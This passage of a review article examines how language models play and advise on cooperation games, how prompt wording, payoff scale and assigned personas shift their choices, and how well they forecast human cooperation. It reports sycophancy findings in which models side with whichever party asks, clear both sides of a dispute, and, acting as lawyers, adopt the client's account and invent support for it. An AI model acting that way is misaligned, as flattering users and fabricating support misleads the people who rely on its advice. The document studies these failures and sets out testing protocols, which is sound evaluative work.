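| "Think about winning." | 0 | 4 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0 | 5 | 6 | 62 | 40 |
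| "Play like a pro." | 62 | 47 | 42 | 67 | 40 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | 80 | 96 | 90 | 80 | 76 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | 80 | 99 | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 100 | 81 | 100 | 92 | 82 |
| "Be a saint." | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Much of this comes from models following instructions, such as defecting when the prompt tells them to exploit the other player. Defecting is also the right response to "Try to get more points than the other agent", because a player who always defects never scores less than its opponent. But that is a bad goal, because two players who both pursue it get 1 point each per round when they could have had 3 by cooperating. A manager who asks a model to make sure Firm A comes out ahead of Firm B is setting the same goal, perhaps without meaning to.

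The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" is more worrying because it is close to what a firm would naturally write, and it only tells the model to pursue the reward that the prompt had already defined. Claude had cooperated in four of the five situations before, but with this instruction it never did. Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, in 12 and 15 of 50 trials respectively.

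Constant defection is usually a poor way to maximize points over several rounds. With the same payoffs, these are a player's totals after ten rounds, assuming that neither player knows which round is the last:

| Strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Reciprocating therefore has the higher expected total if the partner has more than a 1/17 (about 6%) chance of playing tit-for-tat. Constant defection does better against lenient partners, and it also earns 30 against Forgiver. But a player who knows nothing about the partner would need to be almost sure of meeting a defector to justify defecting from the start.

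GPT-5 and Llama handled the sentence better. In every trial, both still opened with cooperation and kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. Llama switched to grim trigger. After taking advantage of the other player, GPT-5 cooperated again in 16 of 50 trials, down from 27. Both changes are reasonable for a player that cares only about its own points and expects retaliation.

The sentence does not always have this effect. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, including GPT-4o, mostly cooperated despite a similar instruction. They were told the chance of another round and could reason before answering, whereas Pal and colleagues told their models only that there would be several rounds and required a single-letter answer. A model that has to answer immediately may use the argument for a one-shot game. It is therefore safer to write "maximize Firm A's total over the whole relationship,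 allowing for how Firm B will respond" and to let the model reason first. Neither study tested this exact wording, so a firm should test it before relying on it.

The kinder sentences can also make a model easy to exploit, which the averages don't show. When the prompt said not to exploit the other player, Claude and GPT-4o still cooperated in all 50 trials after the other player had exploited them. "Be a saint" had the same effect on every model except Llama. An opponent of such a player can score 5 points every round while the player scores none.

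The instruction "Play like a pro" comes closest to changing only the wording, since it adds no goal or fact. Many people add a line like this to their prompts, believing it can only help. The instruction barely affected Gemini and GPT-4o, but the number of trials in which Claude cooperated after taking advantage of the other player fell from 50 to 5, and Llama's fell from 49 to 0.

The experiment used only one wording of each sentence, so it can't show whether a close paraphrase, such as "earn as many points as you can", would have had the same effect.

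### Friends, rivals and contracts

Early models differed in how much the story around a game affected their choices. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Lorè and Heydari gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four one-shot games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the harmony game and snowdrift. (Snowdrift is like the prisoner's dilemma, except that a player whose opponent defects does better by cooperating.) They presented each game as a summit between two countries, a meeting of two chief executives, a negotiation over environmental rules, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, or a chat between friends. Each model answered every combination of game and story 300 times.

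GPT-3.5's choices depended mostly on the story, and it often played all four games alike. In one explanation, its reason for defecting in the harmony game was that 2 points were more than 3. GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the payoffs, but it distinguished only two groups of games, playing snowdrift like the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt like the harmony game. Llama 2 distinguished all four games in most stories, though the story still affected its choices.

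The chat between friends raised cooperation in all three models. GPT-4 almost always cooperated with a friend in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the prompt said the game was a single event. One of its explanations was that there would be no later chance to repair the friendship. That reasoning makes sense for real friends, who do meet again, but it contradicts the prompt's one-off setting. For advice on a one-off exchange, it is better to use a story that doesn't suggest a continuing relationship.

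Some stories add a moral consideration to the payoffs. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) uses three business settings in which the more profitable act is wrong. Partners in a joint venture can break a contract by misreporting their earnings. Rival AI companies can train their models on data that violates users' privacy. Two manufacturers can make a household cleaner with a cheaper formula that harms the environment. Each setting has a prisoner's dilemma version and a public goods version, and a neutral version serves as a baseline. The prompts do not state a goal.

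| Model | Cooperation, neutral (%) | Cooperation, moral story (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

These increases are not framing errors, because a signed contract creates duties, and possibly damages, that the stated payoffs leave out. An adviser should notice these, so the worrying models are those whose choices hardly changed. Qwen3-235B chose the profitable act more than 90% of the time even when it meant breaking a contract, violating privacy or polluting.

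Most models behaved best in the contract story and worst in the privacy story. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the contract story is about partners and the others are about competitors. The poor results in the privacy story are a concern for decisions about sharing data, because the people at risk are often customers who take no part in the decision. Cooperation between the firms may even violate those customers' privacy. A model that treats "cooperate" as the moral choice could then recommend the wrong act and give plausible reasons for it, so the prompt should state the legal limits on sharing separately from the payoffs.

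The same experiment is the best evidence that ordinary paraphrasing can have little effect. Backmann and colleagues reworded two of their prompts in three ways each, and cooperation changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. However, they tested only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated so rarely overall that its cooperation rate may have had little room to fall.

### Stakes, units and translation

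Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which choice is best for a firm that cares only about its own money. The same is true if the firm also gives a fixed weight to the other firm's money, because the value of every choice is still multiplied by ten. But people and firms can have reasons to choose differently when the stakes are higher. Someone who would give up $2 to feel decent might not give up $2,000, and a firm may have to be more careful if a loss could bankrupt it.

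*Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) tested three older models on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player could keep a sum or send it to the other player, who would receive double. In the human experiment it copied, people cooperated less as the sum rose from 100 to 400 yen. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate instead rose from 53% to 64%, and Gemini 1.0's rose from 57% to 65%. GPT-4's stayed at about 8%.

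A question's position in the conversation mattered more than the stakes. Each conversation contained three games, one for each sum, and all the models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whichever sum came first. A firm that asks about several scenarios in one conversation may therefore get different answers because of the order in which it asks. Polachek and colleagues also tried a second description of the same game, which called the choices Strategy A and Strategy B from the start. GPT-3.5's cooperation at 400 yen fell from 64% to about 47%. Gemini's changed by only a few points, and GPT-4 stopped cooperating altogether.

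Recent models can be far more sensitive to the size of the payoffs. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play copies of themselves in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, and multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 68% to 87%. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B each varied by less than 10 points. The models' rates moved in different directions, so their average varied by only 15 points.

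The largest departures came at the smallest payoffs, where the prompt contained decimals such as 0.06. The experiment can't show whether the size of the numbers or how they were written caused this. Either way, a firm that enters its payoffs in millions may get different advice from one that enters the same amounts in dollars. Whole numbers between about 1 and 100 seem safest, but the firm should still try at least one other unit.

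Han and colleagues also ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model, which makes a simple cultural explanation unlikely. Each model's sensitivity to the payoff scale varied about twofold between languages, and four of the five models were most sensitive in English.

A translated prompt can easily become a different game, as a flaw in two of the translations shows. All versions gave the payoffs as penalties. The English version told the model to minimize them, but the Chinese and Arabic versions told it to maximize its reward. If the other player defects, the penalty is 6 for defecting and 10 for cooperating. If the other player cooperates, it is 0 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. A model that read those numbers as rewards would find cooperating better in both cases, by 4 points or by 2.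 A firm should have someone check the goal sentence in the translation before blaming a model for answering differently in another language.

### Assigned personalities

Giving the model a personality in the prompt is a way of requesting a different goal, so its answer should change to match. Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 roles such as "a selfless philanthropist" and "a ruthless equities trader", with three descriptions of each type. The model played six rounds against scripted partners. It cooperated 67% of the time in altruistic roles, 62% in cooperative ones, 41% in selfish ones and 34% in competitive ones. With no role or a neutral one, the figure was 56%.

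That order is the one we would hope for, but the roles controlled cooperation only loosely. Within each type, cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 37 to 39 points, more than the 33 points between the altruistic and competitive averages. The spread came from the partners' behaviour, the model's randomness and other details that Phelps and Russell varied on purpose, including capital letters, the partner's pronoun and the names of the options.

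Some newer models cooperate more when told they are selfish than when told they are cooperative. Han and colleagues added either "You are cooperative" or a line telling the model that it was selfish. The table shows how many percentage points more the model cooperated when told it was cooperative. A negative figure means it cooperated more when told it was selfish.

| Model | No payoff above 1 | Larger payoffs |
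|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3-235B | −91 | −68 |

Han and colleagues could not establish the reason. Their prompt used the traditional story of a criminal interrogation, so a model could take a "cooperative" suspect to be one who talks to the police, which counts as defecting in the game. That misreading would explain Qwen's and Grok's results, but not why Claude and Gemini changed direction when the numbers got larger. A firm that tells its model to be "a cooperative partner" should check that the model becomes more cooperative in the sense the firm intends.

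### Are newer models steadier?

Older comparisons suggested that newer models would be less affected by wording. GPT-4 followed the payoffs more closely than GPT-3.5 did, and its answers changed less when Polachek and colleagues reworded their game. The 2026 results do not continue that trend.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on two one-shot group games. In one, four players took tokens from a shared resource. In the other, they contributed to a common good that paid out only if the total reached 60. The prompt included a pre-filled answer and one of four sentences saying that the model could change it. In the resource game, answers moved on average towards each pre-filled number, even 26 tokens, which is neither best for the group (about 11.5 each)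 nor the equilibrium (about 18).

The wording around the pre-filled number strongly affected how closely models followed it. "Select whatever number you prefer" made them follow it less in both games, while "The system suggests" made them follow it more in the resource game but not in the contribution game. The same model could follow the number closely with one sentence and almost ignore it with another. A data-sharing form with "do not share" already ticked could affect a model's recommendation in the same way.

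A follow-up by Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026), tested ten models on dividing a sum of money. In the ultimatum game the other player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, while in the dictator game the other player must accept it. A self-interested player should therefore offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. Only five of the ten models consistently offered more in the ultimatum game, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest, offered less. Adding one sentence that asked for human-like decisions raised offers in seven of the ten models.

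These experiments leave out the largest current models with time to reason, which may well be steadier. Han and colleagues used mostly small, cheap models, and Montero-Porras and colleagues switched off reasoning in the GPT models so that they could read the probability of each answer. Pal and colleagues' results give only mixed support for the idea that large reasoning models are steadier, since GPT-5 handled "Maximize your own number of points" well but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, did not. A firm therefore can't assume that its model is steady because it is new.

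### A rewording test for a sharing decision

The test below uses the two firms' payoffs in units of $10,000. All eight versions include the payoffs, an 80% chance of another quarter, Firm B's record of reciprocating, and the goal. Sharing is the right answer in each version.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | None: "Firm A" and "Firm B", payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and −2 |
| 2 | Call Firm B a long-standing partner |
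| 3 | Call Firm B a direct competitor |
| 4 | Give the payoffs in millions of dollars: 0.03, 0.05, 0 and −0.02 |
| 5 | Give them as shortfalls from the best outcome: 2, 0, 5 and 7 |
| 6 | Add "Answer like an expert negotiator" |
| 7 | Pre-select "withhold" on the form, and say that the software sets this default |
| 8 | Replace "maximize Firm A's total" with "leave Firm A with the most money at the end of the relationship" |

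The firm can run each version 100 times in fresh conversations, at the settings it will use in practice, and record how often the model recommends sharing. It can swap the order of the two options in half the runs, and add a translated version if it works in more than one language.

Some variation between versions is inevitable. With eight versions and 100 runs of each, the highest and lowest rates would differ by more than about 21 percentage points by chance at most one time in twenty. With 50 runs of each, that figure rises to about 30 points, so someone running a smaller test could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the wording.

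A swing of more than about 20 points between wordings should disqualify the answer, even if most runs of every version recommend the same thing. Suppose the model recommends sharing 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under another. Two colleagues who each ask once, using different wordings, will get conflicting advice 34% of the time. If both wordings gave 90%, they would disagree 18% of the time. The cutoff is a judgement, and a firm might prefer 10 points where a mistake is irreversible, as it often is once the firm has shared data. Detecting a 10-point swing takes about 460 runs per version.

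If the model recommends sharing in most runs of one version and clearly recommends against it in most runs of another, the firm should not use the model for the question as currently worded. It can add any fact that the changed wording might have implied, rewrite the goal sentence and repeat the test. If the answer still reverses, the firm should work out the decision from the payoffs by hand.

A model that passes must still respond to the incentives, as in the earlier protocol. Its recommendation should change to withholding if the chance of another quarter falls to 20%, or if the receiver's gain falls from 5 to 1. If it doesn't, the model's answers were steady only because it was ignoring the numbers.

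## Checking whether a model gives good strategic advice

A model can play a game well and still give bad advice about it. In most of the experiments described so far, the prompt stated the payoffs and the model collected points for itself. A manager at Firm A who wants advice about sharing incident records supplies messier information, such as notes from a phone call, a guess about Firm B's motives and a hint of what the board would like to hear. The model must use this information to identify the game, predict what Firm B will do, and recommend what serves Firm A's aim.

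How a model plays reveals little about these skills. A model given the payoffs in its prompt doesn't have to identify the game, and it can do well in a long relationship by playing tit-for-tat, which requires no forecasting. A model's choices also depend on both its expectations and its preferences. If it cooperates, it may expect cooperation in return, or it may simply put weight on the other player's points. An adviser needs accurate expectations, but Firm A should decide how much to care about Firm B. Progress in either expectations or preferences doesn't guarantee progress in the other. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

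### Identifying the game

Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) tested advice directly in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*. In their prompts, a player asked for advice on what to do with 10 euros. In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 advised giving the other person an average of 6.44 euros. In the ultimatum game, where the other person can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, it advised offering an average of 4.13 euros. The dictator figure was higher at every temperature setting and for players of every age group and gender.

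The recommendations for the dictator and ultimatum games are inconsistent whatever the player wants. Someone who is happy to give away 6.44 euros in the dictator game, where the other person has no say, has no reason to offer less in the ultimatum game, where a low offer might be refused. The ultimatum advice looks sensible on its own because people offer about 4 euros in that game, compared with the 3 or so they give in the dictator game.

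Schmidt and colleagues also asked the model questions about the rules, ten times each. It answered all the questions about the dictator game correctly. But when asked how much the proposer has after a rejected offer of 2 euros, it consistently answered 10, which would have been right in the dictator game, instead of 0. When asked what the other person has after accepting 2 euros, it answered 7 in eight of the ten trials. A proposer who thinks rejection costs nothing has less reason to be generous, which may explain the lower offers, though the researchers didn't ask for the model's reasoning. They point out that a user would be unlikely to notice the misunderstanding, because the advice looks normal.

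The rest of the advice was also uneven. GPT-3.5 suggested giving more to someone who had given the player a larger gift, but less after a small gift than after none. It rarely advised rejecting an unfair offer. Accepting is a good choice for someone who only wants money and won't meet the other person again. GPT-3.5 advised rejection more often at higher temperatures, possibly because they make all its answers more random.

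GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but half of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues later tested on these two games had a similar problem.

A firm can test this skill with invented cases written the way its own staff write. One might mention that preparing a quarterly file takes $20,000 of an analyst's time, that Firm B's head of security credits the last file with preventing a $50,000 loss, and that either firm can leave the arrangement after any quarter. Before recommending anything, the model should fill in the four payoffs for each firm, identify whether the game repeats, and list any missing information. Changing a sentence or two turns the case into a harmony game, a stag hunt or wasteful sharing. Another version should leave out the cost of sharing, and the model should request it. A model fails the test if it gets the payoffs wrong, even if it recommends the right action, because the recommendation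 was right only by luck.

### Forecasting what people do

Researchers have mostly studied forecasting by having models play in people's place. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small open models. It repeated an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games against random opponents. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 and mutual defection 5. The other two payoffs varied, giving 121 games that included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts, harmony games and snowdrift games. Each model played each game 20 times.

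The people cooperated in 48% of their decisions. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared difference between a forecaster's cooperation rate and people's rate in the same game.

| Forecaster | Average cooperation (%) | Correlation with people | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 0.89 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57 | 0.79 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 0.70 | 30 |
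| Nash equilibrium | 50 | 0.78 | 31 |

Llama did better than the equilibrium on both measures, but its typical error of 18 points was only slightly smaller than that of a constant guess. The published figures imply that people's cooperation rate had a standard deviation of about 20 points across the games, so guessing 48% every time would have given a typical error of about 20 points. Llama was much better at ranking the games because its cooperation rates rose and fell in the right places, although they moved too much. Scaling down these movements to fit the human data would have cut its error to about 9 points. A firm can use such a model to judge which of two arrangements will attract more cooperation, but should not take its percentages literally.

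The match also took a good deal of preparation. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, Llama's cooperation looked almost random. They revised the prompt repeatedly, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and used Qwen to filter out answers with errors in logic or arithmetic. The result is therefore a good fit to known data, which is easier to achieve than a correct forecast. To test forecasting, they had Llama play 320 games that the festival visitors had not played, and registered its choices as predictions to be tested in future experiments.

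*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* used the same Llama and Qwen models in a repeated game, and neither matched people well. Qwen, which had been closest to the equilibrium in the one-shot games, now cooperated in every round. When partners kept changing, most of the models cooperated far more than people did, and Llama cooperated even more than it had with a fixed partner. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which required a single-letter answer and always listed the cooperative option first. Still, the result shows that a model can imitate people well in one set-up and badly in another, so a firm would need human data from its own kind of decision to know which to expect.

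### Asking for a forecast

A more direct test is to ask the model what people will do. *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test for a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. Each player gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 5. The researchers asked each model 200 times how likely a human second player was to cooperate after each opening move, and compared the answers with data from an earlier experiment with people.

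The last two columns, calculated from the payoffs, show what the first player would expect to earn if the percentages in that row were correct.

| | Cooperate after cooperation (%) | Cooperate after defection (%) | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | 47 | 16 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| What people expected | 48.6 | 19.6 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4's forecast | 65.3 | 58.8 | 21.3 | 33.5 |
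| GPT-3.5's forecast | 59.2 | 68.7 | 19.8 | 37.5 |

Both models overestimated cooperation, but their more harmful error was in predicting how people react to defection. People were 31 points less likely to cooperate after a defection. GPT-4 predicted a drop of only 6.5 points, and GPT-3.5 predicted a rise. Because GPT-4 underestimated the drop, an adviser that used its forecast to maximize the first player's income would recommend defecting, even though cooperating paid slightly more.

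GPT-4's play showed no sign of this. It cooperated as first player in 88% of trials, and Bauer and colleagues could explain nearly all its choices by assuming that it gave weight to both players' payoffs. Someone who judged it by its play would have expected it to recommend cooperation to a selfish client. These models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still works. A firm should always ask for two forecasts of what Firm B will do, one if Firm A shares and one if Firm A withholds.

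### An average person and a particular partner

Even a model that perfectly imitated the average person could give poor advice about Firm B, as the festival experiment shows. Its researchers sorted the participants into five types, each with a simple rule. The last column applies these rules to the stag hunt from the first section. In that game, each firm gets 3 if both share, a firm that shares alone loses 2, and all other payoffs are 0.

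| Type | Share of people (%) | Rule | In the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20 | Aim for the best possible outcome | Shares |
| Pessimist | 21 | Avoid the worst possible outcome | Withholds |
| Envious | 30 | Avoid ending up behind the other player | Withholds |
| Trustful | 17 | Always cooperate | Shares |
| Undefined | 12 | No consistent rule | Shares about half the time |

If Firm A knows only these averages, it should estimate a 20 + 17 + 6 = 43% chance that its partner will share. This is just above the 40% needed to make sharing worthwhile, so it should share, with an expected gain of 0.15. If Firm A knew its partner's type, it could share with optimists and trustful partners and withhold from pessimists and envious ones. Its expected gain would then be 1.17, nearly eight times as much. Companies won't divide into types in the same proportions as festival visitors, but in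 any mixed population, most of a forecast's value comes from evidence about the particular partner, such as its past reports, its contracts with others and who now runs its security team.

How accurate the forecast must be depends on the decision. In the repeated game with an 80% chance of another quarter, tit-for-tat beats constant withholding if at least one partner in six reciprocates. A forecast of 30% when the true figure is 60% would still lead to the right advice there, but the same error would reverse the advice in the stag hunt.

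A firm can test forecasts on its own past dealings, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. It gives the model what it knew at the time, asks for the probability that the partner would share, and takes the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for sharing, 0 for withholding). Averaging these over many cases gives the Brier score, where lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. If a partner shared in 80% of past quarters, always answering 80% scores 0.16, so a model that doesn't score below 0.16 is no better than that simple rule. Past cases only test the forecast for the action the firm took, because there is no recorded outcome for the alternative. To test the forecast for the alternative, the firm can change the evidence, for example by adding two late reports, and check that the probability falls.

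### Do models favour collaboration?

A model may also recommend one kind of strategy out of habit. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, looked for such habits with seven choices that managers often face:

- exploring new markets or exploiting the existing business
- centralizing or decentralizing authority
- short-term or long-term performance
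- competing with rivals or collaborating with them
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiating a product or competing on cost
- automating jobs or using technology to augment workers.

Romasanta and colleagues put each choice 50 times to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, and GPT-5 through its API, the interface that other programs use. Almost all the models strongly favoured differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They disagreed substantially only on exploration versus exploitation. Romasanta and colleagues say that collaboration is a recommendation that "will surface again and again", but they give no percentage for it and don't print the prompts. A lean towards collaboration is plausible, but its size is unclear.

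The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT to see whether better prompts would help. They reversed the order of the options, addressed the model as the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward. These changes shifted the preferences for differentiation and augmentation by less than 2%. Answers to the other five choices shifted by 22% on average, mostly because of the order of the options, which alone made the favoured answer 19% less likely when reversed. In another large set of trials, the researchers described different organizations, from a tech startup to a traditional construction company, in varying detail. This context changed the share of favoured answers by only 11% on average, sometimes up and sometimes down.

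A lean towards collaboration is not an error in itself. Romasanta and colleagues argue that neutral models would have clustered near 50%, but they did not define right answers, and an even split is not a right answer either. If collaborating is better for most firms, a good adviser who knows nothing else about a firm should recommend it every time. An adviser who recommended it in 25 of 50 identical conversations would be choosing at random.

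The order effect is better evidence of a fault, since reversing the options doesn't change the question. It is harder to say whether an 11% effect for context is too small, because a startup and a construction company might both do well to collaborate. Judging that would have required some cases in which the facts clearly favoured competing.

A firm can test advice about sharing by writing 20 cases in which the payoffs make sharing right and 20 in which they make it wrong. If the firm cares only about its own money, the wrong cases can include wasteful sharing, one-off exchanges and announced last rounds. Suppose the model recommends sharing in 19 of the 20 cases where it is right, but also in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. A test that used only promising partnerships would have missed this harmful lean towards sharing. Watching the model play games might not reveal it either, since recent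 models from several of the same developers almost always defect in one-shot games played for points.

When ChatGPT was free to avoid choosing, it often recommended doing both. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap" and advise treating such an answer as a red flag, because low cost and differentiation require conflicting capabilities. That rule is too strict for data sharing, since a firm can send some records and keep others, but the adviser has to work out how partial sharing changes the payoffs. If each firm sends half of every type of record, the cost falls from 2 to 1 and the benefit from 5 to 2.5, so the dilemma is the same at half the size. If they send only the technical traces of an attack and leave out customer details, the cost might fall to 0.5 and the benefit only to 4. The continuation probability needed for cooperation would then fall from 0.4 to 0.125. A recommendation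 to share some of the data is therefore good advice only if it specifies which part to share and explains why.

### Agreeing with whoever asks

A model should adopt the aims of the principal it advises without assuming that the principal's version of the facts is correct. Firm A is entitled to advice that puts its own money first, but a model serves it badly by agreeing that Firm B is "obviously freeloading" when the records show one late report. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy, and it is common when people ask about conflicts.

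Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every poster to be at fault, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. In a later experiment, a model the researchers had made sycophantic mentioned the other person's perspective less often than one they had not. That would be a serious omission in strategic advice, because Firm A can't forecast Firm B's choice without considering how the situation looks to Firm B. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better, so a firm can't rely on user satisfaction to choose a model for advice.

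A model that tells both sides of the same dispute that they are in the right contradicts itself, which is a surer sign of error than disagreeing with Reddit readers. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested for this with 1,000 disputes, each told once by each party. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of disputes through its API, but in only 43% through its consumer app. That model was an exception, because the apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs across the study's four models and its other measures, which included softening criticism and accepting the user's account of events. A firm should therefore test a model through the app or API its staff will use.

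The same problem appears in professional advice. In *DLawBench* (2026), models acting as lawyers often adopted the client's account and used their legal knowledge to support it. They also invented some of the support. Their memos could cover the client's facts well but still fail to correct disputed ones against the court record. Greater expertise may therefore make this kind of bad advice more persuasive. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that past conversations can make the problem worse, so it is safer to ask important questions in a fresh conversation with memory switched off.

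Telling a model to be impartial is a weak remedy for bias. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model both tended to side with the user, and that instructions to ignore the user's position didn't solve this. In a related test on decisions such as loans and promotions, they asked GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender. The instruction more than doubled the gap between its answers and those it gave when that information was really missing. Showing the model the answer of a copy that had never received the information did work.

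The two firms' decision is easy to test in this way because their payoffs are symmetric. One firm asks the model for advice as Firm A, then as Firm B, then as an outsider describing "Firm X" and "Firm Y". The payoffs, forecasts and recommendation should be the same in all three. If the real firms differ in size or costs, the recommendations may reasonably differ, but the model's estimates of the payoffs and of what each firm will do should not depend on who is asking.

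The firm should then change the aim and keep the facts the same. In a one-off exchange, the model should recommend withholding if Firm A cares only about its own money, and sharing if it gives Firm B's money half the weight of its own, since sharing is the better choice once that weight passes 40%. If the manager hasn't stated an aim, the model should ask. GPT-3.5 didn't ask in the dictator game, and advised people to give away most of their money although they had expressed no wish to be generous.

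For a real decision, the manager should read the blind "Firm X" answer directly rather than ask the model to take it into account. Christian and Mazor found that models given the blind answer sometimes departed from it in the user's favour.

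## How AI advice changes what people do

Good advice doesn't help Firm A if its manager ignores it, and it can backfire if Firm B becomes less willing to share after learning that Firm A uses a model. Both outcomes depend on how people react, so the evidence has to come from experiments with human participants.

### Taking advice from a model

Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, compared advice from people with advice from a chatbot in three one-shot games. The paper's 2024 appendix gives the payoffs in tokens worth one US cent each. In the stag hunt, picking Yellow earned a player 50 tokens for certain. Picking Blue earned 100 if the other player also picked Blue, and nothing otherwise. In the public goods game, two players had 100 tokens each, and whatever they put into a shared pot grew by half before they split it. In the dictator game, one player had 100 tokens to divide.

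Advice from humans and advice from chatbots both made players more cooperative or generous, but human advice had a larger effect. In their abstract, Babin and Chauhan report that human advice raised the probability of choosing Blue by 14%, contributions to the pot by 19% and giving in the dictator game by 8%. They don't specify the comparison group there, so these could be gains over chatbot advice or over no advice. Players also preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it.

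The human advice led to more cooperation, but it wasn't necessarily better for the person who took it. It may have been better in the stag hunt, where Blue is the better choice whenever the other player is more than 50% likely to choose it. But in the public goods game, each token a player contributed returned only 0.75 to that player, and in the dictator game a player got nothing back for a token given away. In those two games, players who wanted only money did better with whichever adviser led them to give less.

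The wording of the advice may explain part of the difference. Human advice was more specific and appealed more to social norms, while the chatbot's advice explained the reasoning and focused on risk and strategy. But in at least one version of the experiment, players chose their source of advice, and those who chose a human may have been more cooperative to begin with. A trial registered by Lin (2024), *The effects of different types and sources of advice on promoting cooperation*, would avoid this problem by assigning human or ChatGPT advice at random, but the registry lists no results.

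### Advice as an excuse

A manager who withholds records might hope to be punished less because a model recommended it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested whether advice has this effect. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or a person recommending one of the two options. Then 633 people in the United States judged the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing a decision-maker, who lost 3 points for each point spent.

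The judges spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice when the decision-maker had received no advice. They spent about 20% less (4.34 points) if the advice had been selfish and 13% more (6.12 points) if the decision-maker had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from the model or a person made no difference to the punishment, although the judges held decision-makers more responsible for following a model than for following a person.

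These judges were bystanders who knew only which option the advice had favoured, and the injured party was a charity. Here the injured party would be Firm B, which could end the exchange, so Firm A shouldn't count on even a 20% reduction. The increase for ignoring generous advice is the more useful warning. If Firm A's files show that the model recommended sharing and the manager withheld anyway, the advice could make Firm A look worse.

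### When the other side may have an adviser

Atella-Suri and Kube studied people who weren't allowed to use AI. In one condition, 81 participants knew that nobody in their group of four could use it. In the other, 80 participants learned that the ban didn't cover everyone in their group. All of them played the public goods game and the relative of the stag hunt described earlier, in which the lowest effort in the group determines what everyone gets from the project.

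| | Nobody could use AI | Others might use AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, out of 20 tokens | 9.53 | 7.39 | 22% |
| Effort, out of 20 hours | 12.62 | 10.40 | 18% |

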